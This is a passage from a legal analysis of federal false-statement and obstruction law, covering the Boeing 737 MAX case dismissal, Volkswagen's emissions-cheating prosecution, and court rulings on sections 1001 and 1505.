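O'Connor called the claimed litigation risk "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession covering every element of the charge. Prosecutors had also warned that Boeing might contest whether it had breached the 2021 agreement, but Boeing had left that decision entirely to the prosecutors. He was equally critical of the decision to drop the monitor. The government had insisted that Boeing could not fix its culture without one, but now trusted Boeing to choose its own consultant.

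The government's best evidence that it might lose at trial was Forkner's acquittal. O'Connor distinguished the two cases, reasoning that Forkner had presented himself as a scapegoat for wider failures at Boeing, while the case against Boeing targeted its corporate culture. That reading is doubtful because the charge was based on two pilots' conduct, and especially because prosecutors had said in 2021 that the misconduct was not pervasive. Boeing's promise not to dispute the facts is a much better reason to think a conviction was likely.

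None of this allowed O'Connor to refuse to dismiss the case. Under Fifth Circuit precedent, a judge must presume that prosecutors are acting in good faith and cannot replace their view of the public interest with his own. He could refuse if, for example, they had taken a bribe or dropped the case because they disliked a victim. In *United States v. Cowan* (1975), a trial judge refused to dismiss serious charges because he thought the defendant's plea bargain was too lenient, and the Fifth Circuit reversed him. O'Connor concluded that his own objections were legally no stronger than that judge's.

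O'Connor had been able to reject the 2024 plea, which would have convicted Boeing and put it on probation, but he could not reject a deal that left it without a conviction. Denying the motion might have achieved little anyway, because the Department of Justice had promised in the NPA not to prosecute Boeing for this conduct even if he did. Some families asked O'Connor to appoint a special prosecutor, but he refused.

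### The families' appeal

The families turned to the Fifth Circuit under the Crime Victims' Rights Act, which gives victims the right to confer with prosecutors and to be treated fairly. The court ruled against them on March 31, 2026. It found that prosecutors had met their duty to confer by discussing the proposed NPA with the families on a video call in May 2025. The Act did not give the court jurisdiction to review whether dropping the case was in the public interest.

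The families also feared that too much time had passed for prosecutors to charge Boeing again if it broke the new agreement, but the Fifth Circuit disagreed. The original charge was still pending when the parties signed, so the time limit had not expired, and Boeing had agreed that prosecutors could bring any charge that was still timely on that date.

The court also declined to decide whether prosecutors' failure to consult the families in 2021 made the original agreement invalid, because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement and made the challenge moot. In 2023, the same court had told the families that their request for relief was premature. According to *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (Chiem, 2026), they asked the full court to review the ruling, arguing that it created a "mootness" loophole for corporate defendants. Their concern is understandable, since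 Boeing's own breach had prevented the families from challenging its first deal.

On May 22, 2026, the court denied a rehearing and issued an amended opinion, according to the Department of Justice's public case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The result did not change, and the ruling took effect on June 18.

### Certifications that count under section 1001

Prosecutors never charged Boeing under section 1001, but they used the statute to strengthen both agreements. Paragraph 30 of the 2021 agreement required the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify, when the term ended, that Boeing had reported any evidence of fraud as promised. The parties agreed to treat the certification as a material statement to the executive branch under section 1001 and section 1519, which punishes falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation or other federal matter.

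The 2025 agreement has similar clauses that refer only to section 1001. Boeing's executives must certify that the company has kept its promise to report fraud and has met its compliance obligations. The certifications are due within 30 days of the end of the agreement's term. The term lasts until at least late May 2027 unless prosecutors end it early.

Such a clause makes it hard for a company to argue that its statement was immaterial or was not addressed to the federal government. An agency could ask for the same clause in any agreement it negotiates, even if no rule requires the company to give the agency information. Prosecutors would still have to prove the other elements of section 1001, so not every mistaken certification would be a crime.

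## How was Volkswagen charged for deceiving emissions regulators?

Unlike Boeing, Volkswagen was convicted. In March 2017, it pleaded guilty to three felonies after selling about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests. The conspiracy ran from 2006 to 2015, and for about 18 months of that time regulators were asking the company why its cars polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory.

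### How the software worked

Under the Clean Air Act, a manufacturer cannot sell a new car in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that it meets emissions standards. The application must include the results of standard tests. It must also describe and justify every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part of the design that senses something such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emissions controls in response. The EPA does not certify cars with a defeat device, which is a device that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the vehicle from damage.

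In 2006, Volkswagen managers realized that they could not build a diesel engine that met strict new US limits on nitrogen oxides and attracted enough buyers. Engineers working under them wrote software that recognized the official test's published driving pattern and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

Some engineers objected. In the statement of facts attached to its plea agreement with the Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that a supervisor heard about the software at a meeting in November 2006, decided to go ahead, and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, put a different defeat device in larger engines. The device injected less of the fluid that removes nitrogen oxides outside of tests, so the car could have a smaller fluid tank and a bigger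 trunk.

### What Volkswagen told regulators

In March 2014, Volkswagen employees learned that researchers at West Virginia University had measured the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. Two were Volkswagens, and they emitted up to about 40 times the limit that applied in the official test. The California Air Resources Board, which certifies cars for sale in the state, asked the company to explain the gap. The board coordinated with the EPA, ran its own tests, and asked increasingly detailed questions.

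Volkswagen engineers set up a task force to draft answers to the regulators' questions. Supervisors decided to hide the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. On October 1, 2014, employees told the California regulator that driving patterns and technical issues accounted for the difference in emissions. Until mid-2015, the company kept offering software and hardware "fixes" without revealing the real cause.

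Volkswagen also misdescribed a software update that it installed in customers' cars during maintenance. Parts had begun to fail in 2012, and engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They updated the software to check whether the steering wheel was turning, since nobody turns it during a laboratory test. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update, released around 2014, was meant to improve the cars. It was actually meant to reduce the strain by helping the cheating software tell tests from normal driving.

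The regulators eventually threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On August 5, 2015, two employees met a California official and again did not disclose the device. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fifth Superseding Indictment* (2018), which charged several former managers, the two employees blamed "irregularities" or "abnormalities". The indictment also quotes an email in which one of the two, Oliver Schmidt, wrote that a manager was keeping a colleague away from a later meeting "so he would not have to consciously lie."

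Supervisors approved a script for the next meeting with the California regulator, on August 19. An employee departed from the script and revealed that some cars treated their emissions differently during a test. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on September 3, but only for its smaller engines. Audi employees had told the California regulator in March that the larger engines did not have the same problem, and the regulator had approved the 2016 models the next day. Volkswagen publicly denied on November 2 that the larger engines contained forbidden software, but Audi admitted to the EPA on November 19 that they did.

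### The three counts

The U.S. Department of Justice charged Volkswagen in its *Third Superseding Information*. The first count was conspiracy under section 371, and one of its three alleged aims was to defraud the United States by obstructing the EPA's lawful function of implementing and enforcing emissions standards for new vehicles. This aim covered the whole effort to mislead the agency, including what employees said in meetings.

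Volkswagen gave many of its false explanations to the California regulator, a state body that section 371 does not protect. But that regulator was coordinating its questions with the EPA, and manufacturers included the regulator's conclusions about their cars' diagnostic systems in their EPA applications. Prosecutors could therefore treat the lies to California as a way of obstructing a federal agency.

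The other two aims were to commit wire fraud and to violate the Clean Air Act. The wire fraud aim concerned the customers Volkswagen had persuaded to buy "clean diesel" cars, and the Clean Air Act aim concerned the certification papers. Prosecutors did not charge the company with either crime as a separate count, but including them as aims gave prosecutors two ways to prove the conspiracy without relying on the courts' broad reading of "defraud".

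The second count was obstruction of justice under section 1512(c), for destroying documents to keep them out of grand jury and EPA proceedings. Unlike section 1505, the part of section 1512(c) that prosecutors used specifically covers tampering with records and other objects. This count punished the destruction of evidence separately from the deceit, and prosecutors did not need to prove an agreement.

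The third count was entry of goods by false statement under section 542. Prosecutors had to prove that Volkswagen brought goods into US commerce by means of a statement that it knew was false and that was material to the goods' entry. The main false statement was a label on each car's engine declaring that the car met federal and California emissions rules. US Customs and Border Protection relied on these labels to decide whether the cars could enter the country, so this count covered the deception of a second federal agency. Again, prosecutors did not need to prove a conspiracy.

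### Why the Clean Air Act made the case easier

The Clean Air Act offense covers material false statements and certifications in required documents, as well as knowing omissions from them. The rules specified what a certification application had to contain, so Volkswagen had little room to argue that it had no duty to disclose its software. Whether a defendant had such a duty can decide a case about silence under the general statutes.

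Because the omission is itself the crime, prosecutors need not prove a "trick, scheme, or device", as they must for concealment under section 1001, or an agreement, as they must under section 371. Materiality was also easy to prove, because the EPA would have refused to certify the cars if it had known about the software.

The omission was probably easier to prove than the false certification. For each application, a Volkswagen representative signed a statement, limited to the company's "information and belief", that the emissions controls would not contribute to an unreasonable risk to public health, except as the standards allowed. A defence lawyer could have argued over which risks are unreasonable or what the company believed, but would have found it much harder to explain why a required description of a device was missing. The 2018 indictment relied on both the omission and the certification,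 and accused three managers of causing them.

However, this offense covers only documents that the Act requires. It does not cover a false explanation at a meeting unless the company repeats the falsehood in a required document. Prosecutors therefore needed the defraud clause to charge Volkswagen for much of what it did after the 2014 road tests.

### Deceiving a test without a false sentence

The official test results accurately showed that the cars met the limits in the laboratory. Volkswagen deceived the EPA by making the cars behave differently there, so the results misled the agency about emissions in normal driving.

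The defraud clause can cover this directly, because deceit and trickery do not have to involve words. The crime can also be complete before anyone submits a result. In the 2018 indictment, prosecutors listed design work from 2006 and 2007 among the overt acts, although Volkswagen did not apply to certify the first cars containing the software until April 2008.

The Clean Air Act offense, by contrast, requires a document, and prosecutors could charge it because Volkswagen had to file applications. If the EPA had tested the cars without requiring any paperwork, rigging the test could still have been a conspiracy to defraud the United States, but this offense would not have covered it. Prosecutors based the section 542 count mainly on the information customs officials got from the engine labels, not on the rigged test alone.

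Without the companies' admissions, Volkswagen would probably have been much easier to convict than Boeing. Volkswagen rigged a test, whereas Boeing gave the FAA AEG an accurate briefing about MCAS and failed to correct it after the design changed. The purpose of Volkswagen's software was strong evidence of intent, and as early as May 2006 an engineer had warned in an email that it was "pure" cheating and could not go into the US engine. Prosecutors had to infer Boeing's intent from what two pilots knew and wrote. Volkswagen had also left out information that the rules expressly required, while Boeing's admissions did not identify a rule that required an update.

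### How prosecutors arrived at $2.8 billion

Prosecutors based the fine on the loss Volkswagen had caused. They set that loss at $8.54 billion, half their estimate, because arguing over the figure in court would have been risky for both sides.

Volkswagen's fine range depended partly on its culpability score under the Sentencing Guidelines. Every organization starts with five points. Volkswagen received five more because a senior figure in a unit of at least 5,000 employees had taken part in the crime, condoned it or willfully ignored it. It received another three for obstruction and lost two for cooperating and accepting responsibility. The total of 11 set the range at two to four times the base fine.

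| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base fine | $8.54 billion |
| Range after multiplying by 2 and by 4 | $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion |
| Bottom of the range, less about 20 percent for cooperation | About $13.8 billion |
| Credit for civil settlements | $11 billion |
| Agreed criminal fine | $2.8 billion |

A discount of exactly 20 percent would have produced a fine of about $2.67 billion, so the actual discount was closer to 19 percent. The credit for what Volkswagen had already agreed to pay to compensate car owners and reduce nitrogen oxide pollution reduced the fine far more. Volkswagen neither endorsed nor contested the prosecutors' calculation, but it accepted the fine as reasonable.

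According to the plea agreement, the obstruction count alone could have added no more than $500,000 to the fine. The three extra points for obstruction mattered more because they raised the score that determined the multipliers. The maximum fine for the other two counts was twice the gain or loss, which made a fine in the billions possible.

Judge Sean Cox of the federal district court in Detroit accepted the agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. Volkswagen also received three years of probation, with an independent monitor. It separately agreed to pay $1.5 billion in civil penalties to settle environmental, customs and financial claims, according to the department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

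### The people prosecutors charged

Two Volkswagen employees went to prison in the United States. One was James Liang, an engineer who had calibrated the software to recognize the US tests. He pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy, and Cox sentenced him to 40 months, taking his cooperation into account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*. Cox also fined him $200,000. The punishment was harsher than prosecutors had requested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case* (2017).

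Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to one Clean Air Act violation. He received 84 months in prison and a $400,000 penalty, which Fortune (2017) reported were the maximum under his plea deal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*, he admitted that he learned of the defeat device in the summer of 2015 and met regulators twice that August without revealing it. His sentence was more than twice as long as Liang's, although he had joined the deceit years later. Liang's cooperation may explain part of the difference.

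Prosecutors charged 11 other people between 2017 and 2019, including Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. They allege that, at a meeting in July 2015, he approved continuing the concealment. In July 2026, the EPA still listed Winterkorn and seven of the others as fugitives. The Star's *US issues arrest warrant for former VW CEO* (2018) explains that Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. A US warrant therefore has little effect on a German who stays in Germany.

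Some of them have faced trial in Germany. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. One of the four, Heinz-Jakob Neusser, was also a defendant in the US case and received a suspended sentence of one year and three months, according to Fortune (2025). The convictions were still under appeal in November 2026. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* reports that the court had provisionally halted the case against Winterkorn, who denies criminal responsibility, because he was unfit to stand trial.

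The U.S. Department of Justice has not announced any section 1001 charges against individuals in these cases. Its case page, *United States v. Volkswagen*, lists conspiracy, wire fraud and Clean Air Act charges against the Volkswagen employees and an Audi manager. When prosecutors charged four more Audi managers in 2019, the department announced counts of "making false statements", but these were also under the Clean Air Act. This is probably because the Act already covered the most important false documents and made omissions from them a crime. Section 1001 appears in Volkswagen's plea agreement, but only to cover a future certification by its executives that the company had reported any new evidence of wrongdoing as promised.

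## When is a false statement or a concealed fact a crime under section 1001?

Section 1001 fits a false answer to an agency more directly than section 371 does, because prosecutors do not have to prove an agreement or a plan to obstruct the agency's work. In the Boeing and Volkswagen settlements, however, prosecutors used section 1001 only to give legal force to certifications that executives would sign later.

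### The three prongs

Section 1001 of the U.S. Code applies to anyone who acts "knowingly and willfully" in "any matter within the jurisdiction" of any branch of the federal government. It lists three ways to commit the crime, which lawyers call prongs.

Subsection (a)(1), the concealment prong, covers anyone who falsifies or hides a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". An engineer might violate it by moving the results of failed tests into a private folder before inspectors arrive, even without telling them anything untrue. Prosecutors would generally have to show that the law required the company to disclose the results.

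Subsection (a)(2) covers "any materially false, fictitious, or fraudulent statement or representation", spoken or written. Prosecutors do not have to show that the speaker had a duty to provide the information. In *United States of America v. Lazanda Moore* (2006), the Seventh Circuit gave the example of an earlier case in which it had upheld a man's conviction for submitting a false spreadsheet, even though he had no duty to submit it.

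Subsection (a)(3) covers making or using a document while knowing it contains a materially false statement. A manager who forwards a colleague's test report to an agency, knowing that one of the figures is invented, can commit this crime even if the manager wrote none of the report.

A single false letter may violate both (a)(2) and (a)(3), and prosecutors can choose between them. The choice between those two prongs and concealment matters more, because concealment is harder to prove.

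### No oath, no warning and no need to deceive anyone

In October 1993, agents from the Labor Department and the Internal Revenue Service visited James Brogan at home. They asked whether he had received cash or gifts from a real estate company while he was an officer of the union that represented its workers. He had, but he answered "no". The agents told him only afterward that they had company records showing the payments, and that lying to federal agents was a crime. A jury convicted him of making a false statement as well as taking the money.

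Falsely denying guilt can violate section 1001, even if the denial is a single word. Many appeals courts had exempted simple denials under a doctrine they called the "exculpatory no", but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it in *Brogan v. United States* (1998). Brogan argued that the statute covered only lies that interfered with the government's work, and that a bare denial did not. Justice Scalia answered that the statute covers "any" false statement, and that any relevant falsehood interferes with an investigation because an investigation is meant to uncover the truth.

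A false answer can be a crime even if the agency doesn't rely on it or believe it. In Brogan's case, the agents already had the records, so he had little chance of fooling them, but this was no defense. Scalia thought it would be "exceedingly strange" if the crime depended on how credulous the investigator was.

Scalia also rejected the argument that courts should narrow the statute because its penalties seemed harsh. If judges could do that, he reasoned, they could just as easily require an oath or a warning about the consequences of lying, neither of which the text requires. The Fifth Amendment allowed Brogan to stay silent but did not give him a right to lie.

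Critics of this reading worry that investigators can create a felony by asking a question they already know the answer to, and that prosecutors might then punish the denial more severely than the original wrongdoing. Scalia replied that Brogan had shown no history of such abuse and that the complaint should be addressed to Congress. The worry is serious for a person whom agents surprise at home, but much weaker for a company whose lawyers have weeks to prepare a written answer.

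### Which government business counts

A matter can fall within an agency's "jurisdiction" under section 1001 even if the agency cannot issue licences or binding orders, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Rodgers* (1984). Larry Rodgers had told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped, and two weeks later he told the Secret Service that she was involved in a plot to kill the president. In fact she had left him, and he wanted the agents to find her. The two agencies spent more than 250 hours investigating his stories.

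The lower courts dismissed the charges because a 1967 decision had limited "jurisdiction" to the power to make "final or binding determinations", and the FBI and the Secret Service could investigate but not decide anyone's rights. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It read "jurisdiction" in its ordinary sense, as covering "all matters confided to the authority of an agency or department" and excluding only matters peripheral to the agency's business. The narrower reading would have left out most of what federal agencies do.

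The statute's history supports this result. An earlier version applied only to people who intended to cheat or defraud the government. In 1934, Congress removed that condition and extended the law to any matter within an agency's jurisdiction. New regulatory agencies that depended on accurate information had urged the change.

After *Rodgers*, it matters little whether an agency regulates the speaker. The agency needs only the authority to do the work in question, and the Court repeated its earlier view that a "statutory basis" for requesting information is enough. The agency also does not have to make the first contact, since nobody had asked Rodgers for anything. This reading is important for bodies such as CAISI that rely on voluntary agreements.

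A false statement can also be a crime under section 1001 when it is made to someone outside the federal government. LaZanda Moore ran a Milwaukee neighbourhood organization that received federal housing grants through the city. She misled city officials about her family's financial interest in the grants. The Seventh Circuit upheld her conviction because the city was administering a program of the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and had to enforce its rules.

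Under subsection (c), section 1001 covers only two kinds of dealings with the legislative branch. The first is administrative business, such as payment claims, purchasing, personnel matters and documents that a law or rule requires someone to submit to Congress. The second is an investigation or review conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress, consistent with House or Senate rules. The statute therefore probably applies to a company that gives a false safety figure to a committee investigating its products, but probably not to one that gives the same figure in an unsolicited letter to a senator about a bill.

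### When a false statement is material

The leading case on materiality, *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), concerned false statements on HUD loan documents. The trial judge told the jurors that the statements were material, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional. Materiality is an element of the crime, so a jury must find it beyond a reasonable doubt.

Both sides in *Gaudin* accepted that a statement is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence, or [be] capable of influencing" the decision of the body it addresses. A false statement can therefore be material even if it did not change the agency's decision. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Materiality*, an entry in its archived manual for prosecutors, the wording comes from *Kungys v. United States* (1988), a case about revoking a person's citizenship.

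A false statement is not a crime under section 1001 if it is immaterial. David Safavian was chief of staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property. In 2002, he asked the agency's ethics staff whether he could accept a free flight from Jack Abramoff, a lobbyist, to a golfing trip in Scotland. He wrote that his host had no business before GSA and did all his work on Capitol Hill. In *United States of America v. David H. Safavian* (2008), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reasoned that the remark about Capitol Hill would have been inaccurate but immaterial if Abramoff had also lobbied some other executive agency. The ethics officer needed to know only whether Abramoff had business with GSA.

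Prosecutors can prove materiality by asking officials what difference the truth would have made. At Moore's trial, a HUD official testified that if the city had known the facts, it would have rejected her organization's application or made the organization request an exception. The Seventh Circuit thought the city's repeated questions about her family were sufficient evidence of materiality by themselves. A company will therefore struggle to persuade a jury that a fact was unimportant if the agency had asked for it directly.

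The Seventh Circuit also described materiality slightly more broadly, as the capacity to affect "a government function". That wording would help prosecutors where an agency tests products or gives advice but makes no formal decision.

### Concealment takes more than silence

To prove concealment under section 1001, prosecutors must show a "trick, scheme, or device", so silence alone is usually not enough. The judge at Safavian's trial told jurors that they could convict him for any knowing omission intended to deceive. The D.C. Circuit noted that this instruction left out part of the crime, but it reversed his concealment convictions for a different reason.

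Courts disagree about whether a defendant who failed to disclose a fact must also have done something to hide it. Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviewed the main decisions in *United States of America v. Gregory B. Craig* (2019). In a 1989 case about a credit union that had not filed required reports on cash transactions, the First Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove some act of concealment beyond the failure to file. But a trial court in Washington held that deliberately withholding a fact, despite a duty to disclose it, was itself an affirmative act.

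Jackson concluded that a scheme requires active falsification or concealment, "and not merely passivity or silence." On that view, a manufacturer that only misses a reporting deadline has not violated the concealment prong. It might violate it if its staff also kept the problem out of the usual records or told the regulator that nothing was wrong.

Charging a scheme can give prosecutors more time. The five-year limit for a false statement starts when the speaker makes it, but the limit for a scheme starts when the scheme ends. The D.C. Circuit established this in 1956, in the case of a congressman who falsely claimed to employ a clerk and kept drawing the clerk's pay. Prosecutors can therefore use a lie that is too old to charge separately if it was part of a scheme that continued into the last five years.

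### The duty to disclose

When Safavian asked for ethics advice, he did not mention that he had been helping Abramoff, who was interested in two properties that GSA controlled. Safavian had given Abramoff internal information and edited his letters to the agency. The next year, when an investigator from GSA's inspector general interviewed Safavian about the trip, he again did not mention this help. A jury convicted him of concealment for both omissions.

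The prosecutors agreed that Safavian could be guilty of concealment only if he had a legal duty to disclose. They relied first on the general ethical principles for federal employees, such as the instruction to "put forth honest effort". The D.C. Circuit found these far too vague. Employees might face discipline for breaking them, but the principles did not specify which facts to reveal in an interview or a request for advice. The Fifth Amendment requires fair notice of what conduct is criminal, so the court looked for "specific requirements for disclosure of specific information" and found none.

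The prosecutors also argued that anyone who starts answering an official's questions must disclose all the relevant facts. The court replied that section 1001 does not make people choose "between saying everything and saying nothing." Lawyers routinely advise clients to answer truthfully without volunteering more, and under the prosecutors' rule, clients who followed that advice would have risked prosecution.

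The court reversed the concealment convictions and ordered a new trial on the remaining charges, which concerned Safavian's alleged false statements. The case shows that prosecutors can punish an omission only if the defendant had a specific duty to disclose the information. Ammons and Burton (2019) note in *Less Isn't Always More* that Safavian was later convicted on other grounds, so his case does not show that a person can safely mislead investigators.

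General Motors (GM) had such a duty, because federal law required carmakers to report a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days of determining that it was related to safety. GM had installed an ignition switch that could slip out of the "Run" position while the car was moving, which cut the power steering and could stop the airbags from inflating in a crash. By the spring of 2012, some GM staff knew the switch could disable the airbags, but the company did not tell the regulator until February 2014, about 20 months later. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have contributed to the airbags' failure.

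In 2015, prosecutors charged GM under section 1001 with a scheme to conceal the defect, and with wire fraud for misleading car buyers. The charges and GM's admissions accompany the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. $900,000,000 in United States Currency* (2015), the civil complaint the government used to collect GM's payment. Prosecutors put the case on hold for three years under a deferred prosecution agreement.

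GM missed the deadline, and its staff took the problem "offline", outside the company's normal recall process, to gain time to prepare answers for the regulator and the press. During the delay, GM gave the regulator two presentations about how promptly it dealt with safety defects, including airbag defects. The company admitted that the presentations were incomplete and therefore misleading.

Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a defect. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, even an egregious failure was a crime only if the company also violated some other federal law. In GM's case, that other law was section 1001, because the reporting rule gave GM a duty to disclose the defect and what GM did to hide it was a scheme.

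GM settled, so no court tested this theory. At trial, the company might have argued that the five days had not started because the committee of vice presidents that decided on recalls had not yet voted. That argument would have been awkward for GM, because its staff had deliberately kept the problem out of the process that led to the vote. Still, the possibility of such arguments is why prosecutors prefer a rule that states exactly when a company must report.

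### Whether a voluntary inquiry can create a duty

Under *Safavian*, a company that deals with an agency voluntarily can usually leave out an unwelcome fact without violating the concealment prong, as long as no rule requires disclosure. But later decisions show that an agency can create a duty to disclose even when nobody was required to respond to it.

David Bowser was chief of staff to a member of the House of Representatives. In 2014, the Office of Congressional Ethics began investigating whether the congressman had used official funds to pay a campaign adviser. Bowser did not have to take part, but when the office sent him a form requesting all communications with the adviser, he handed over emails from his work account but not from his personal one. He then signed two documents certifying that he had complied fully and acknowledging that section 1001 applied.

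In *United States of America v. David G. Bowser* (2020), the D.C. Circuit upheld Bowser's conviction for concealment. It rejected his argument that a voluntary inquiry could not give rise to a duty to disclose, saying that this "stretches *Safavian* too far". The form stated exactly what the office wanted and warned that withholding it could be a crime, so Bowser had the fair notice that Safavian lacked.

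It is less clear whether questions are enough without such a form. Gregory Craig was a lawyer whose firm had written a report for the government of Ukraine. The Justice Department asked about the firm's contacts with the media to decide whether the firm had to register as a foreign agent. The unit that asked could not compel an answer. Prosecutors alleged that Craig replied but hid his part in publicizing the report, including that he had delivered an advance copy to a journalist's home.

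Judge Jackson allowed the concealment charge to go to trial. She found a duty to disclose in the registration law, which requires foreign agents to report this kind of work, and in the form they must fill in. She held that the duty also arose from Craig's decision to answer the unit's specific questions and then argue against its initial finding. A jury later acquitted him, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

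Her second ground is more doubtful. An investigator had questioned Safavian too, and the D.C. Circuit still found no duty. Jackson distinguished the cases because the questions to Craig concerned facts that a statute might require him to disclose, whereas Safavian had only vague principles to guide him. That distinction is sound, but it means the questions did not have to create a duty by themselves. The Second Circuit went further in *United States v. Stewart* (2006), which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia discusses. It held that an investigator's specific questions about stock trades created a duty to disclose information about those trades.

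### Whether a contract is enough

If a company promises in a contract to give an agency information that no regulation requires, it is still uncertain whether breaking that promise can support a concealment charge. The closest decision is *Moore*, but a regulation backed the contract in that case.

Moore's mother sat on Milwaukee's city council and had voted to award a grant to the organization Moore later ran. HUD's regulations barred officials with a role in the grants from obtaining a financial benefit for themselves or their immediate families. The contract Moore signed with the city repeated this rule and required the organization to disclose conflicts of interest and provide information the city requested. But Moore did not reveal that she was the councilwoman's daughter, and she gave false dates for when her sister had stopped working at the organization.

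The Seventh Circuit held that the contract created a duty to disclose for purposes of section 1001, because HUD had dictated its contents, making it equivalent to a government form, and because the duty was "expressly tied" to properly issued federal regulations.

The court contrasted this with its earlier decision in *United States v. Gimbel* (1987), in which prosecutors accused the defendant of concealing that a customer's cash transactions added up to a reportable amount. The court found no duty because only the instructions on a form, and neither the statute nor the regulations, told banks to combine a customer's transactions for the day. A defendant could use *Gimbel* to argue that a contract not backed by a regulation cannot create a duty either.

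Prosecutors have good support in *Bowser* for arguing that a contract can create a duty to disclose. The D.C. Circuit upheld that conviction based on a form and signed certifications, without identifying a regulation that required Bowser to produce the emails. The court was concerned with whether he had fair notice, and a contract can give a company very clear notice, especially if the company's own lawyers negotiated it. But Bowser had conceded that a government form could impose a duty, so the court did not have to resolve a challenge on that point, and it did not consider an ordinary contract.

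So the wording of an agreement would matter. Prosecutors would have their best case if the agreement listed the information the company must provide, warned that section 1001 applied, and required an executive to certify that the answers were complete. A general promise to cooperate or to share "relevant" information would be closer to the vague principles in *Safavian*. If a company that had made only that kind of promise withheld a bad test result, prosecutors would probably have to find something false it had told the agency.

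## When does misleading an agency obstruct its proceedings under section 1505?

Section 1505 applies only while an agency proceeding or a congressional inquiry is under way, whereas a false answer can violate section 1001 at almost any point in a company's dealings with the government. Section 1505 also covers conduct other than false statements, such as destroying a document, and prosecutors do not have to prove an agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Obstruction of Justice Under Federal Law*, prosecutions under section 1505 are relatively few, and most concern agencies rather than Congress.

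### The elements

In a case involving an agency, prosecutors must prove that a proceeding was pending before a federal department or agency, that the defendant knew about it, and that the defendant intentionally and corruptly tried to influence, obstruct or impede it. Judge McKeown (2025) set out these elements for the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Sullivan*.

An attempt to obstruct does not have to succeed. Judge Lynn Adelman instructed jurors in *United States v. Dugan* (E.D. Wis. 2026) that it was enough to act purposefully, knowing that the natural and probable effect would be to obstruct the proceeding wrongfully. Materiality is not a separate element, though a lie about something trivial would rarely have that effect.

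Whether deleting a record violates section 1505 can depend on when it happens. If an engineer deletes a bad test result in March and an agency opens an investigation in June, the deletion does not violate the section, because no proceeding was pending. If the engineer instead hears about the investigation and deletes the result in July to keep it from the agency, the deletion probably does violate it.

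### What counts as a proceeding

Section 1505 does not define "proceeding". A formal hearing on whether to revoke a licence plainly qualifies, so most disputes concern investigations. Courts have read the word broadly since at least *Rice v. United States* (1966), where the Eighth Circuit held that it covers "all steps and stages" of an agency's action from beginning to end.

The leading decision on investigations is *United States v. Kelley* (1994), which the Eastern District of Wisconsin discusses in a later ruling in Dugan's case. Kelley worked for the US Agency for International Development, conspired to solicit kickbacks from its contractors, and then tried to deceive investigators from the agency's inspector general's office. He argued that section 1505 covered only adjudication and rule-making. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. It said that a proceeding must be more than a "mere police investigation",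 but this inspector general could issue subpoenas and compel sworn testimony, so even the office's preliminary inquiries qualified.

Section 1505 can apply even when the agency has no power to punish anyone. In *United States v. Kirst* (2022), the defendant had lied to the National Transportation Safety Board about a plane crash. The Board has no regulatory or adjudicative authority when it investigates the causes of accidents, but the Ninth Circuit's majority found it sufficient that the Board could issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. One judge thought the lack of that authority put the investigation outside section 1505.

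The agency does not have to use these powers at every step. In *United States v. Schwartz* (1991), customs officials interviewed two men about a shipment of arms held at Kennedy Airport. The Second Circuit treated the interview as part of a proceeding because the officials were investigating whether to seize the shipment formally. A company's staff could therefore obstruct a proceeding by misleading officials in a conversation that feels informal.

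Courts have generally held that FBI criminal investigations are not proceedings under section 1505. In *United States v. McDaniel* (2013), a federal court in Georgia explained that the section generally covers investigations by agencies that make rules, adjudicate or bring civil enforcement cases. That explanation is in some tension with *Kirst*, in which the power to compel evidence was enough. Prosecutors have the strongest case when an agency has both kinds of power, and a much weaker one when it has neither. That difficulty also affects CAISI's voluntary evaluations.

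Prosecutors also have a stronger case if the agency was looking into something specific. In *Marinello v. United States* (2018), a case about a similarly worded tax statute, the Supreme Court distinguished a particular investigation from an agency's routine work. On that reasoning, a company might not violate section 1505 by putting a misleading figure in a routine annual filing, but it might by sending the same figure to investigators who had asked for it.

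The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers objects that there is "no firm answer" to what a proceeding is. The group says it is unfair to expect defendants to tell a proceeding from a police investigation when appeals courts cannot define the difference. This objection is strong for someone officials question without explanation, but much weaker for a company that has received a subpoena or a formal notice of investigation.

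### Whether a proceeding continues after the agency decides

Two immigration cases produced conflicting views in 2026 on whether section 1505 protects an agency's enforcement work. Neither involved a company, but the same dispute could arise if a company misleads an agency that has already made its decision.

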